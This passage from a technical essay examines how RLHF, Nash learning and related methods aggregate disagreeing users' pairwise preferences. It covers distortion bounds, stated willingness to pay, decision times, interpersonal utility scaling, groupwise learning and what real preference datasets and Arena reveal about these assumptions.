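With finite data, the methods differ in how many users and comparisons they need. On the hardest Arena-based population, with a cap of 32 comparisons, the harmonic method found the correct ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 sampled users and tasks. The randomised method found it in 9% of simulations at that sample size and 64% with a million. To reach similar accuracy, the randomised method used fewer total comparisons than the harmonic method (about 2.3 million against 3.2 million) but needed ten times as many users and tasks, so it suits a developer who can reach many people briefly.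 The truncated method never found the correct ranking with a million or more sampled users and tasks.

### Would a second answer be independent?

All of this assumes that a person who sees the same pair twice answers independently each time. Gölz and colleagues don't assume this, and their model allows the two answers to be perfectly correlated.

If everyone repeats their first choice, W is always 0 or d. The harmonic score is then H_d or −H_d, and its average is H_d times the ordinary margin, so the repeats magnify the margin without changing its sign. The tie example remains a tie, and in the example where a wins 47.8% of its comparisons, the method puts b ahead for any number of repeats.

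The harmonic method can fail even if only some users copy their earlier answers. Suppose that in this example some users in each group always repeat their first choice while the others choose afresh each time. With 100 repeats, the method ranks b first if more than 53% of users copy.

Whether people repeat their first choice when they see the same pair again depends on why they sometimes choose the answer they value less. A lapse in attention may not recur, so asking again would give new information. A misreading of the prompt probably would recur, and someone who remembers her first choice may stick to it to seem consistent. Developers could space the repeats out, reverse the order of the answers or paraphrase them. But a person's preferences may change over a few weeks, and a paraphrase may alter the gap in value between the answers, which is what the developer wants to measure.

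The rate at which users repeat their earlier choices is only a limited test of whether those choices are independent. In the tie example, independent choices would match 61% of the time. A rate of 80% could mean that users copy their earlier answers, or that more of them have strong preferences. A rate above 98% would rule out independence at β = ln 99, because even a user with the largest possible gap would contradict herself 2% of the time. Comparing immediate repeats with delayed ones would be more informative.

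Users may also not want to give the repeats, and Aiyer and Shao acknowledge that even a few can be difficult to obtain. Their estimators assume that β is known and the same for everyone. If β is the same for everyone but the developer doesn't know it, the harmonic method's ranking doesn't change, since β only rescales every estimate. But if β varies between users, those with a higher β count for more.

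### Asking how much better an answer is

A more basic objection is that consistent choices needn't reflect strong preferences. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to an answer. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the improved version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as equally important. If that is right, repeated comparisons measure how easily people can tell which answer is better, and collecting more of them won't show how much the difference matters to people.

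Whitfill and Slocum also prove an impossibility theorem, but it differs from the distortion limit. They consider a single preference, which they prefer to interpret as the developer's, and explicitly set aside the problem of combining many people's preferences. This preference ranks whole models, while the data contain only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. They show that no algorithm using such comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

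Improving a model's answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. Suppose that only two models are feasible. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question and the worse answer to a question about style, and model B does the reverse. The comparisons show which answer is better on each prompt. They would be the same whether the medical question mattered a hundred times as much as the style question or a hundredth as much, so they can't determine which model is preferable. This problem would disappear if one model could give the best answer to every prompt.

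The distortion limit, by contrast, applies even to a single prompt and arises because users disagree. It also assumes that random errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which Whitfill and Slocum reject as a measure of importance. The two results share a cause, which is that the data record which option won but not by how much.

Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The loss on 27 of them was higher at the end of training than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

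Their remedy is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay, the sum of money that an improvement would be worth to them. An annotator sees two answers and states the value w of moving from the first to the second. The developer then fits rewards by least squares:

minimise Σ (r(second answer) − r(first answer) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this method selects the most preferred feasible model if the stated sums are exact measures of value. They apply it to one preference, but the same calculation solves disagreement between users. If each user reports her true utility gap between two answers, the average report for that pair is the difference between the answers' average utilities. These differences add up across answers, so a single reward model can fit all of them exactly, and its rewards equal average utility up to a constant. One report per user is then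 enough, the pair distribution no longer biases the result, and ordinary reward maximisation has a distortion of 1 with any KL budget.

Random noise in the reports is a minor problem because it averages out. In the tie example, suppose each user's report has an error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole utility scale. With about 420 users, the average report would still be two standard errors from zero.

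Systematic errors are much more serious. Suppose people understate large gaps by reporting the square root of the true figure, so that 0.1 becomes 0.32 while 1 stays 1. Then a and b tie when the minority is 24% of users, even though a has 3.2 times the average utility of b. That ratio is 2.3 with Bradley–Terry comparisons. With square-root reports, it grows without limit as the majority's utility shrinks. Numerical reports improve on comparisons only if they are close to proportional to utility. Whitfill and Slocum reject simple rating scales because a score of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean five times as much value as a score of 1.

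Money has a meaningful scale, but a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so stated sums may reflect wealth. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's figures by their standard deviation to make them comparable. This is reasonable if annotators differ only in the units they use, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. If the users in the tie example rated only a and b, rescaling would turn the minority's 1 and the majority's 0.1 into votes of equal weight, and b would win by 81% to 19%. Rescaling would do less damage across many prompts, because a user who cares intensely about one answer may care little about others. The annotators also paid nothing, so anyone who wanted more influence over a model could have named a larger sum.

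### Evidence on stated strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of this kind from five annotators, using conversations from Arena and from a dataset released by Anthropic. The annotators reported that naming a sum made comparisons take roughly 6 to 10% longer. In a pair with a high rescaled value (6.34), one answer explained common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers were accurate and the preferred one was more formal.

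They also trained one model on the stated sums and another on ordinary comparisons, then tested how well each model's implied rewards predicted unseen sums. The model trained on sums had a 56% lower mean squared error. This shows that the sums contain a consistent signal. It is weaker evidence that the sums measure utility, since a model trained to predict a quantity should predict it better than a model trained for something else.

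They also found that the sums cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This argument doesn't seem to work, because the model implies a logistic distribution for the random error in a single comparison but allows the gaps to have any distribution across pairs of answers.

Whitfill and Slocum report that models trained with the stated sums scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models trained only on comparisons. This is an encouraging sign that the method is practical, but Arena-Hard is itself based on pairwise comparisons, so a higher score there need not mean higher average utility.

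### Timing the choice

Developers could also record how long each choice takes, which requires no extra question. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better to them. The drift–diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, makes this precise. A person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which we can set equal to her utility gap, and she decides when the total reaches a threshold A in either direction. In suitable units of time,

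probability of choosing x = σ(2Av)

average decision time = (A/v) × tanh(Av)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2A. The second falls as the size of the gap grows.

In the tie example, the minority would take 43% as long to decide as the majority. Choices of a would take 21% less time on average than choices of b, because most of the users with a strong preference choose a. If the labels were swapped, choices of b would be faster. A single timed choice per user would therefore distinguish the two worlds, although the win rate is 50% in both.

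In this idealised model, timed choices determine the average utility gap exactly. Compared with an indifferent user, someone with gap v is e^(Av − v²t/2) times as likely to choose x at time t. The choice is evidence of v's sign, and the time is evidence of its size. The two can be combined into a score whose average for each user is her gap. The score is positive when x wins and negative when y wins, and it is far from zero for quick choices and close to zero for slow ones. Averaging it over users gives the difference in average utility, even if each user answers only once.

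Real decision times are much harder to interpret. A user who compares two long answers spends most of the time reading, and may stop to check a fact or answer the phone. People also differ in how much evidence they want before deciding. An indifferent user with half the usual threshold decides four times as fast, so a method that assumes a common threshold would overestimate the strength of her preference. If such users chose at random, their errors would cancel out in a large sample. But if they tended to pick the longer answer, or the first one, the method would give extra weight to the choices that are least informative about utility.

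## Whether average utility is the right target

Every method so far aims to maximize average utility. To average utilities, a developer must compare one user's utility with another's. A ratio of averages also needs a meaningful zero, and inferring utilities from choices requires an accurate model of how people choose. Even if all three conditions hold, average utility can be high while the model serves some group badly.

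### Comparing utilities between people

Choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap. A user with a gap of 1 and β = 4.6 chooses the better answer 99% of the time, and so does a user with a gap of 0.1 and β = 46. The first user cares ten times as much about which answer she gets, but the second makes fewer mistakes for a gap of any given size. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone has the same β.

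The assumption of a common β determines which answer is better in the tie example. The majority choose b over a only 61% of the time, which under a common β implies that they care little about the difference. But they might care as much as the minority and answer less carefully, with a utility gap of 1 and a β of 0.46. Average utility would then be 0.81 for b and 0.19 for a, so b would be the better answer.

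Repeated comparisons don't solve this problem. With unlimited independent repeats, the methods of Aiyer and Shao recover each user's β times her utility gap, but they can't separate the two factors. Suppose β varies between β_min and β_max, and the developer picks the answer x̂ with the highest average of β times utility. Let x* be the answer with the highest average utility U. Then

β_max · U(x̂) ≥ average of β·u(x̂) ≥ average of β·u(x*) ≥ β_min · U(x*)

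so the loss is at most a factor of β_max/β_min. No method that gives everyone the same policy can guarantee less. Imagine a large number of answers, each the favourite of an equally large group that sees no value in the others. One group has β = 4.6 and values its favourite at 1, while all the other groups have β = 46 and value theirs at 0.1. The groups behave identically, so nobody can tell which favourite is worth ten times as much as the rest, and the loss approaches a factor of 10.

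Variation in β does less additional harm when each user provides one comparison. If β ranges from 4.6 to 46, the proof of Nash learning's guarantee gives a limit of 23.4, barely above the limit of 23.0 when every user has β = 46.

One way to defend a common β is to define utility by what people can tell apart. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest difference in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Under this definition, two users who choose between two answers equally reliably have equal utility gaps between them, so β is the same for all users. β then measures how far apart the best and worst answers can be, in units of noticeable difference. But attentive users count for more than tired or hurried ones, even if both care equally.

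Another approach scales every user's utilities to the same range, with their best answer at 1 and their worst at 0. If a and b were the only answers, every user's utilities for them would differ by 1, and with a common β the answer that wins most comparisons would always have the higher average utility. This scaling counts everyone equally, but it treats a mild preference like an urgent need. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so some users can care little about any answer. They note that this assumption is weaker than the usual ones in voting theory.

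The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In the 1950s, he argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of a society would want the outcome with the highest average utility. He also proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the standard axioms of choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities but does not determine the weights, and choosing them amounts to choosing the common scale.

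The scale therefore has to come from a judgement about how much each person's preferences should count. Gölz and colleagues call average utility "a minimal requirement" rather than defending it as the final goal, and ask whether current methods meet even that requirement.

### Where zero lies

Adding 0.5 to every utility in the tie example changes no one's choices, but it cuts the ratio between the two answers' average utilities from 2.30 to 1.18. The distortion limit depends on assuming that an answer can have zero utility for a user. If utilities ran from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0 to 1, with β = ln 99, the population that splits 50–50 on every comparison would give a loss of at most a factor of about 1.28, however many answers there were.

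For a language model, a natural zero for utility might be getting no answer. But a harmful answer is worse than none, so its utility would be negative. Average utilities could then be close to zero, which would make the ratio very large, or negative, which would make it meaningless.

The alternative is to measure the additive loss, the best achievable average utility minus the average utility a method achieves. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves this difference unchanged. Nash learning is optimal by this measure too. The best permitted policy wins at most half of its comparisons with the Nash policy, so the additive loss is at most the largest advantage in average utility that one policy can have over another while winning no more than half of their comparisons.

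That advantage is largest in populations like the tie example, where the users who prefer the better policy do so by a gap of 1 and all the others share a smaller gap ε. If f(t) = σ(βt) − 1/2, the resulting difference in average utility is

(f(ε) − ε·f(1)) / (f(ε) + f(1))

Choosing the ε that maximises this expression gives the last column below.

| β | Limit on the ratio | Limit on the additive loss |
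|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.067 |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 2.34 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.324 |

Nash learning never loses more than the amount in the last column, with or without a KL budget. No method can guarantee a smaller loss when there are many answers and each user gives one comparison, because the coin-toss populations hide differences of this size. As β grows, the additive limit approaches 0.5, while the ratio grows without bound.

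A developer who objects to the choice of zero can use the additive loss instead and still conclude that some loss is unavoidable and that Nash learning minimises the worst-case loss. Unlike the ratio, however, the additive loss depends on the unit of utility, and both measures require a common scale.

### When the Bradley–Terry model fails

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what a reward model learns when the Bradley–Terry formula may be wrong. They start from the win rates alone. A single set of rewards can reproduce these exactly only if the odds of x beating z always equal the odds of x beating y times the odds of y beating z. Otherwise, fitting gives the rewards whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, as measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair comes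 up.

Even the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards can predict a population's preferences poorly. In the colour example, every user follows the Bradley–Terry model, yet across all users red beats blue 68.4% of the time, blue beats green 59.4% and green beats red 54.9%. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict 57.4%, 48.5% and 44.0%. Each prediction is about 11 percentage points too low, and the last two have the wrong winner.

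Rewards may not measure utility even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that an exact fit is possible whenever the winning and losing answers come independently from two distributions. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. A developer can create such data by pairing answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and always recording the strong model's answer as the winner. If the strong model gives an answer 30% of the time and the weak one gives it 10% of the time, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1, no matter how much anyone values it.

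If individual users don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning's policy still wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, because only the step from win rates to average utility relies on that model. For example, if users tend to pick longer answers regardless of their value, Nash learning will find a policy that wins comparisons, but the policy may win because its answers are long.

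### Utilities as distances

Voting theorists have another way to set a zero point for utility and limit how much people's utilities can differ. In metric distortion, voters and options are points in a shared space, and an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is, with zero distance meaning an exact match. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the chosen option's average distance from voters to the lowest average distance of any available option.

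Distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two answers are 1 apart, each user's distances to them must add up to at least 1. Someone nearly indifferent between them must be about half a unit or more from both. Suppose that in the tie example the minority are at distance 0 from a and 1 from b, while the majority are at 0.55 from a and 0.45 from b. The gaps and choices are the same as before, but the average distance is 0.45 to a and 0.55 to b, a ratio of 1.24 instead of 2.30.

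Gölz and colleagues consider this framework too restrictive. In it, if one user likes both x and y, the two answers must be close together, so anyone else who likes x must also like y. But one user may enjoy both a proof and a poem about prime numbers, while another wants only the proof.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add random errors to the metric model. They reject the usual exponential form of the Bradley–Terry model because doubling all distances would change how often people make mistakes, and they want the choice probabilities to be independent of the unit. They therefore use powers of distance:

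P(voter prefers A to B) = d(B)^θ / (d(A)^θ + d(B)^θ)

Here d(A) is the voter's distance from A, and a larger θ means fewer mistakes. With θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from B as from A chooses A 80% of the time.

Two options can still tie when one is better on average. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, and 41.4% of voters are exactly at A and always choose it. The rest are 0.71 of the way from A to B, and 85.4% of them choose B. Each option then wins half the time, but voters' average distance from B is 1.41 times their average distance from A. If voters always chose the closer option, the ratio in a tie could reach 3.

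Random voter errors also change which voting rules look best. The winner under Copeland's rule may lose to the best option, but only if it beats another option that beats the best one, so its worst-case distortion can be the product of two such ratios. With θ = 2, Goyal and Sarmasarkar bound this distortion by about 1.41², or 2, in large elections, compared with 5 when voters make no errors. Picking a random voter's first choice has a distortion of 3 without errors, but at least 6 with θ = 2 and 101 options, because errors give many poor options a few votes each.

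The Borda count, the rule RLHF follows without a KL budget, also does better when voters make mistakes. If voters never err, its distortion is 2m − 1 for m options. With random errors, the distortion stays bounded as m grows if θ is at most 2, and grows like m^(1 − 2/θ) if θ is larger. At θ = 4, it grows like √m.

The known bounds in this setting for maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning, assume that voters make no mistakes. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that every option with a positive chance of winning has a distortion of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.1. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) combines maximal lotteries with a veto rule and achieves an expected distortion of 5/2, improving on the previous best bound of 2.75. According to Goyal and Sarmasarkar, no randomised rule can achieve less than 2.11.

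By contrast, when utilities can take any pattern, the distortion limit is infinite for users who never make mistakes. The limit is therefore so severe partly because the model allows a few people to care intensely about an answer while everyone else cares little about any answer. Developers who think their users are like this have reason to prefer the unrestricted model.

### Groups that lose out

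Outcomes can also be unequal when the average is high. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first answer. That answer also has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities and is unrelated to Nash learning. One comparison per user isn't enough to pursue this goal either, because an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing preferences both produce a tie. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per user are enough to identify the types of user, which makes it possible to pursue other goals.

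Brodkey and colleagues keep average utility as the goal but apply it to each group separately. The developer names the groups in advance and knows which ones each user belongs to. If no one belonged to more than one group, the developer could run Nash learning on each group. But a user may be both over 45 and a parent, and she can receive only one policy. Training a policy for every combination of K groups would require up to 2^K policies, each trained on little data.

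Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead maintains one policy and one weight for each group. Each user gets a weighted mixture of her groups' policies. When she compares two answers, the algorithm raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. It then shifts all her groups' policies towards the winner and raises the weight of any group whose policy would have scored better than the mixture.

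Suppose the current mixture gives the winning answer 20% of the time and the losing one 60%. In the version of GLHF that draws one answer from the current policy and the other from the remaining answers, the winner scores 0.60/(0.20 + 0.60) = 0.75 and the loser −0.25. The mixture then scores 0.20 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0. A group policy that gives the winner half the time and the loser 20% of the time scores 0.325, so its weight rises. After training, each user receives the average of the mixtures from all rounds.

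Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed policy within the KL budget beats GLHF's policy on average in any of the groups. The argument behind Nash learning's guarantee therefore applies to each group, so GLHF's policy gives each group at least 1/R of the average utility of that group's best fixed policy, where R is the distortion limit. The number of users needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

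Groups whose members agree get a better guarantee. The bound depends on how much average utility a group would gain if each member received their personal favourite instead of the best fixed policy for the group. With enough data, the group's additive loss is at most R − 1 times this gain. In the tie example, the gain is 0.269 − 0.187 = 0.081, so the loss is at most 0.109 for a single group containing everyone. Always answering b would lose almost as much, 0.106. If all members of a group share a favourite and the KL budget allows the model to give it every time, the loss is zero.

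The developer therefore needs to choose groups that reflect what users want, and a minority that the developer hasn't named has no guarantee of its own.

### Two rating studies

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF with ratings, which let them simulate comparisons and then measure average utility directly. The first study used the ratings of four coffees mentioned earlier, from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They rescaled the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 and set aside some respondents to help choose the groups. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

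In the second study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. Two of the answers were wrong. Brodkey and colleagues combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents, so this study contains no human preferences.

Each respondent in the training data made one simulated comparison. The researchers then calculated each group's distortion on held-out respondents and recorded the worst group's figure in each run. The table shows the averages at β = 4.

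| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.093 | 1.059 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.227 | 1.318 |
| Nash learning | 1.267 | 1.316 |

The first two methods chose which pairs to compare as training went on, whereas Nash learning used random pairs. With random pairs, GLHF still achieved 1.105 and 1.103, so most of its advantage came from using the groups.

These losses are far below the limit of 2.07 at β = 4, partly because there are so few options. With four or six options and no KL budget, the largest loss the coin-toss argument can force is 1.64 or 1.76, respectively. But losses stayed small even when respondents never made mistakes, where the limit for a large number of options is infinite. Nash learning's average worst-group distortion was then 1.28 for coffee and 1.36 for the answers, and its average distortion for coffee drinkers as a whole was only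 1.005. In these data, a single policy noticeably lowers utility for some groups, but in the coffee study it hardly lowers the population's average utility.

The coffee study is a weak test, though, because little was at stake. When respondents made no mistakes, serving all four coffees equally often gave a worst-group distortion of only 1.12, better than Nash learning's 1.28. The KL budget also kept every policy from serving any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. In the second study, Nash learning's worst-group distortion of 1.36 was a real improvement over choosing at random, which gave 1.74, mainly because it produced a wrong answer a third of the time.

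The objections to average utility discussed earlier also apply to these results. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a one-point increase in rating as equally valuable to everyone and assign the lowest rating a utility of zero. If a coffee rated 1 out of 5 had a utility of 0.2 instead, and a coffee rated 5 still had a utility of 1, every distortion above 1 would be closer to 1.

GLHF's theoretical guarantee doesn't explain its good results, because the samples were too small. Each training set included about 430 people aged 45 or over. For that group, the 95% confidence bound on a rival policy's winning margin is 2.6, but no margin can exceed 1. The researchers also chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, which favours a method that treats groups separately.

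Both studies suggest that ordinary disagreement over a few options causes much smaller losses than the worst case. They provide less evidence about a language model that can give an enormous number of answers. A small minority of its users may badly need an answer that hardly anyone else values.

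## What real preference data say about the assumptions

The limit can matter more in practice when β is large, because the worst-case loss is a factor of 1.08 when β is near 1 and a factor of 5 when β is 10. The loss also depends on how much users' wishes differ, how many comparisons each person makes, and which responses developers ask people to compare.

### Estimating β from repeated choices

The most direct evidence on β comes from people who judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time.

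If a user chooses x with probability p each time, independently, her two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, and so β × gap = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The study also recorded how strongly people preferred the answer they first chose:

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Implied p | Implied β × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 0.88 |
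| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.80 | 1.39 |

These estimates are rough, and they treat all the gaps in a row as equal. Sampling error alone allows an overall figure between about 0.8 and 2.0. Participants could also call two answers about the same, and a switch to that option counted as a failure to match. If 18% of the repeats were ties, as in the main data, the overall figure would rise to 2.3. But the estimate would be too high if participants remembered their first choice and stuck to it.

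Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap. A product of 1.39 could mean a β of 1.39 and a gap of 1, which would give a distortion limit of 1.16. It could also mean a β of ln 99 and a gap of 0.30, with a limit of 2.34, or a β of 10 and a gap of 0.14, with a limit of 5.00.

The match rate does give a lower bound on β and on the distortion limit. No utility gap can exceed 1, so if choices are independent, a match rate of 73.9% requires a β of at least 1.70 and a limit of at least 1.23. The true β is probably well above 1.70, because the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers in a pair, and the difference between two competent answers is likely to be a small part of the range from the worst possible answer to the best.

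A developer could try to measure β by pairing excellent answers with useless ones and counting how often people choose the useless one. At β = ln 99 this happens once in 100 comparisons, but at β = 10 only once in about 22,000. Misclicks would far outnumber choices that rare. A constant rate of misclicks moves every choice probability towards one half in the same proportion, which leaves the ratio of slopes, and so the limit, unchanged. Users who pick the useless answer 1% of the time might therefore have a β of 10 and a limit of 5, rather than a β of ln 99 and a limit of 2.34. To tell these cases apart, the developer would also need pairs with smaller gaps of known size.

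A single β may not exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that researchers often give each annotator a separate rationality parameter, which plays the role of β. The review criticizes this approach for keeping each annotator's parameter fixed across contexts. The same person might judge computer code more carefully than poetry.

### Do people differ, or do they make mistakes?

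Two people may choose different answers because they want different things or because one of them misread the question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind of disagreement signal and the second noise. It recommends reducing noise through clearer instructions and better methods, and preserving the signal for analysis. The distortion limit arises only from the signal, but ordinary agreement rates don't distinguish signal from noise.

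Those rates also vary widely between tasks. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared answers to 300 prompts and agreed almost 80% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels. All three agreed in 39% of cases and exactly two agreed in 53%, so two annotators picked at random would agree 57% of the time. Agreement was highest in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people rated 300 responses and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967.

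An agreement rate of 80% does not necessarily mean that people have different values. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators labeled 100 comparisons that its authors consider objectively decidable. All three gave the same label on only 70, two of the three matched on 25, and all three differed on 5, so two annotators chosen at random would agree 78% of the time. Mistakes and unclear cases can therefore produce about as much disagreement as *TaP* found.

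To separate signal from noise, a developer can compare how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with strangers. Let p be a user's chance of choosing x over y, which varies between users. If repeated choices are independent, then

rate of agreement with oneself − rate of agreement with a stranger = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across users. The difference is zero when everyone has the same utilities, no matter how many mistakes they make. In the tie example, users would agree with themselves 61% of the time and with strangers 50% of the time. About 160 repeated choices, and as many pairs of choices by different people, would put a difference of that size two standard errors above zero.

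Both rates must come from the same pairs of answers. In the memory study, participants judged answers to their own questions, so their choices can't be compared with each other's. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a more suitable design, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were rather than which they preferred. When they saw pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and 18 of 24 for form. Yet different annotators agreed less about meaning than about form. Because individuals were about equally consistent on both, the extra disagreement about meaning probably reflects real differences in judgement, although with so few repeats this is only suggestive.

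This test is needed even with a large sample. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in model answers, randomly split its human data into halves and found almost the same overall preferences in each, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, which shows that it had enough data to estimate win rates. But in the tie example, two large halves of the data would also agree almost perfectly, because both would show a win rate of 50%.

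### Lopsided disagreement

Pairwise comparisons can identify the better answer even when users' preferences really differ. Suppose that for each pair of answers, users' utility gaps are spread symmetrically around their mean. If the mean is zero, every user who prefers x by some amount has a counterpart who prefers y by the same amount, so the win rate is exactly 50%. Raising the mean raises everyone's chance of choosing x, so the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons always has the higher average utility. The tie example doesn't meet the symmetry assumption because it has a few strong preferences and many weak ones.

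*The Sign Estimator* builds a training method on this fact. The method chooses rewards that put as many comparisons as possible in the right order, whereas standard reward fitting chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The paper also identifies a bias in standard fitting. When utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of users' utilities. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the user's probability of choosing one answer over the other, so the users who choose most consistently get the least weight.

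The paper tested both methods on simulated users calibrated to real people, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. Standard fitting disagreed with the population's average preferences 12% of the time, and the new method 8%. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights fell from 63° with standard fitting to 41° with the new method, where 90° would mean no relation. Standard fitting therefore makes noticeable errors in a fairly realistic simulation, but the error rate doesn't measure how much utility users lose, because two answers ranked in the wrong order may be almost equally good.

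These simulations evaluate reward functions, and the groupwise rating studies by Brodkey and colleagues cover choices among four or six fixed options. Neither paper measures the distortion of a trained language model.

The memory study shows how close real comparisons can be. The table counts each tie as half a win for the answer that used memory:

| Condition | Win rate of answers that used memory |
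|---|---|
| Instructed to use memory sparingly | 51% |
| Ordinary instructions | 48% |
| Instructed to use memory freely | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 56% |

At β = ln 99, a win rate between 38% and 62% doesn't determine which option has the higher average utility. Ignoring sampling error, only the Gemini result would determine this, in favour of answers without memory. If β were 1, all six results would. A developer deciding whether to use memory would therefore draw different conclusions from the same votes depending on β.

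### How often one person answers

The strongest form of the theorem assumes one comparison per user, and public data come close to this. Arena's January 2024 dataset, which Aiyer and Shao cite, contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 votes per user. These votes may be on different prompts, so a typical user may well have voted only once on any particular prompt.

Paid studies collect more judgments from each person, but not necessarily more about each question. The memory study kept an average of 9.4 judgments per participant, nearly all about different questions. Whitfill and Slocum's five annotators gave roughly 5,000 judgments each, which is enough to learn a great deal about them, but five people can't represent the users of a widely used model.

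Judgments on different prompts can still be useful if a person's preferences follow a pattern. Someone who always chooses the shorter answer when a question is factual will probably do so on the next factual question too. The theorem covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves this information out. A developer can use this information only if the dataset records who made each choice.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects discard information before fitting a reward model by taking a majority vote among annotators and keeping only the winner. This makes a narrow and misleading win look decisive. In the earlier example, b wins 52.2% of comparisons despite its lower average utility. A majority of three random annotators favours b 53.3% of the time, and a majority of all users always favours b. When every pair comes up equally often, a reward model fitted to these majority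 labels follows Copeland's rule, so its distortion without a KL budget is at most twice the limit.

### How developers choose the pairs

DPO trains directly on recorded pairs of answers, so its results depend on where the answers came from. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies how the distribution of answers shapes the trained policy and applies this analysis to online training, where the model writes new answers as it trains. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* warns that DPO can perform much worse when the model's own outputs differ from the answers in the data.

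That problem could arise even if all users agreed, because the model has to generalise to answers that nobody compared. Sampling both answers from the reference model may help, although the trained model will gradually move away from the reference. This sampling also reduces the worst-case losses caused by disagreement.

Real datasets also depart from the assumption that developers draw the two answers independently. In the memory study, every pair contains one answer with memory and one without, both from the same model, so two answers that used memory are never compared. An AI evaluator also sorted 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. This design is sensible for a study of memory, but a developer who trained a reward model on such pairs could not rely on RLHF's guarantees, which require independent draws.

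### Arena and other leaderboards

The same mathematics applies to Arena, which fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all its visitors' votes, even though Arena ranks models rather than answers. Gölz and colleagues treat each language model as an alternative and each combination of a visitor and a prompt as a user. A model's average utility is then its expected usefulness for a random visitor and prompt.

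If Arena drew the two models in each comparison independently, the worst-case ratio of the best model's average utility to the top-ranked model's would be between 3.15 and 5.50 at β = ln 99. However, Gölz and colleagues say that Arena samples new and highly ranked models more often, and they warn that some sampling patterns of this kind could make the ratio unbounded.

Suppose the three colours in the earlier example are language models. If all three pairs come up equally often, the fit ranks red first, green second and blue third. But green narrowly beats red when the two are compared directly. If the site shows the top two together more than 2.8 times as often as each of the other pairs, green moves into first place despite its lower average utility. Red and green remain the top two, so a site that keeps pairing the leaders wouldn't correct the mistake.

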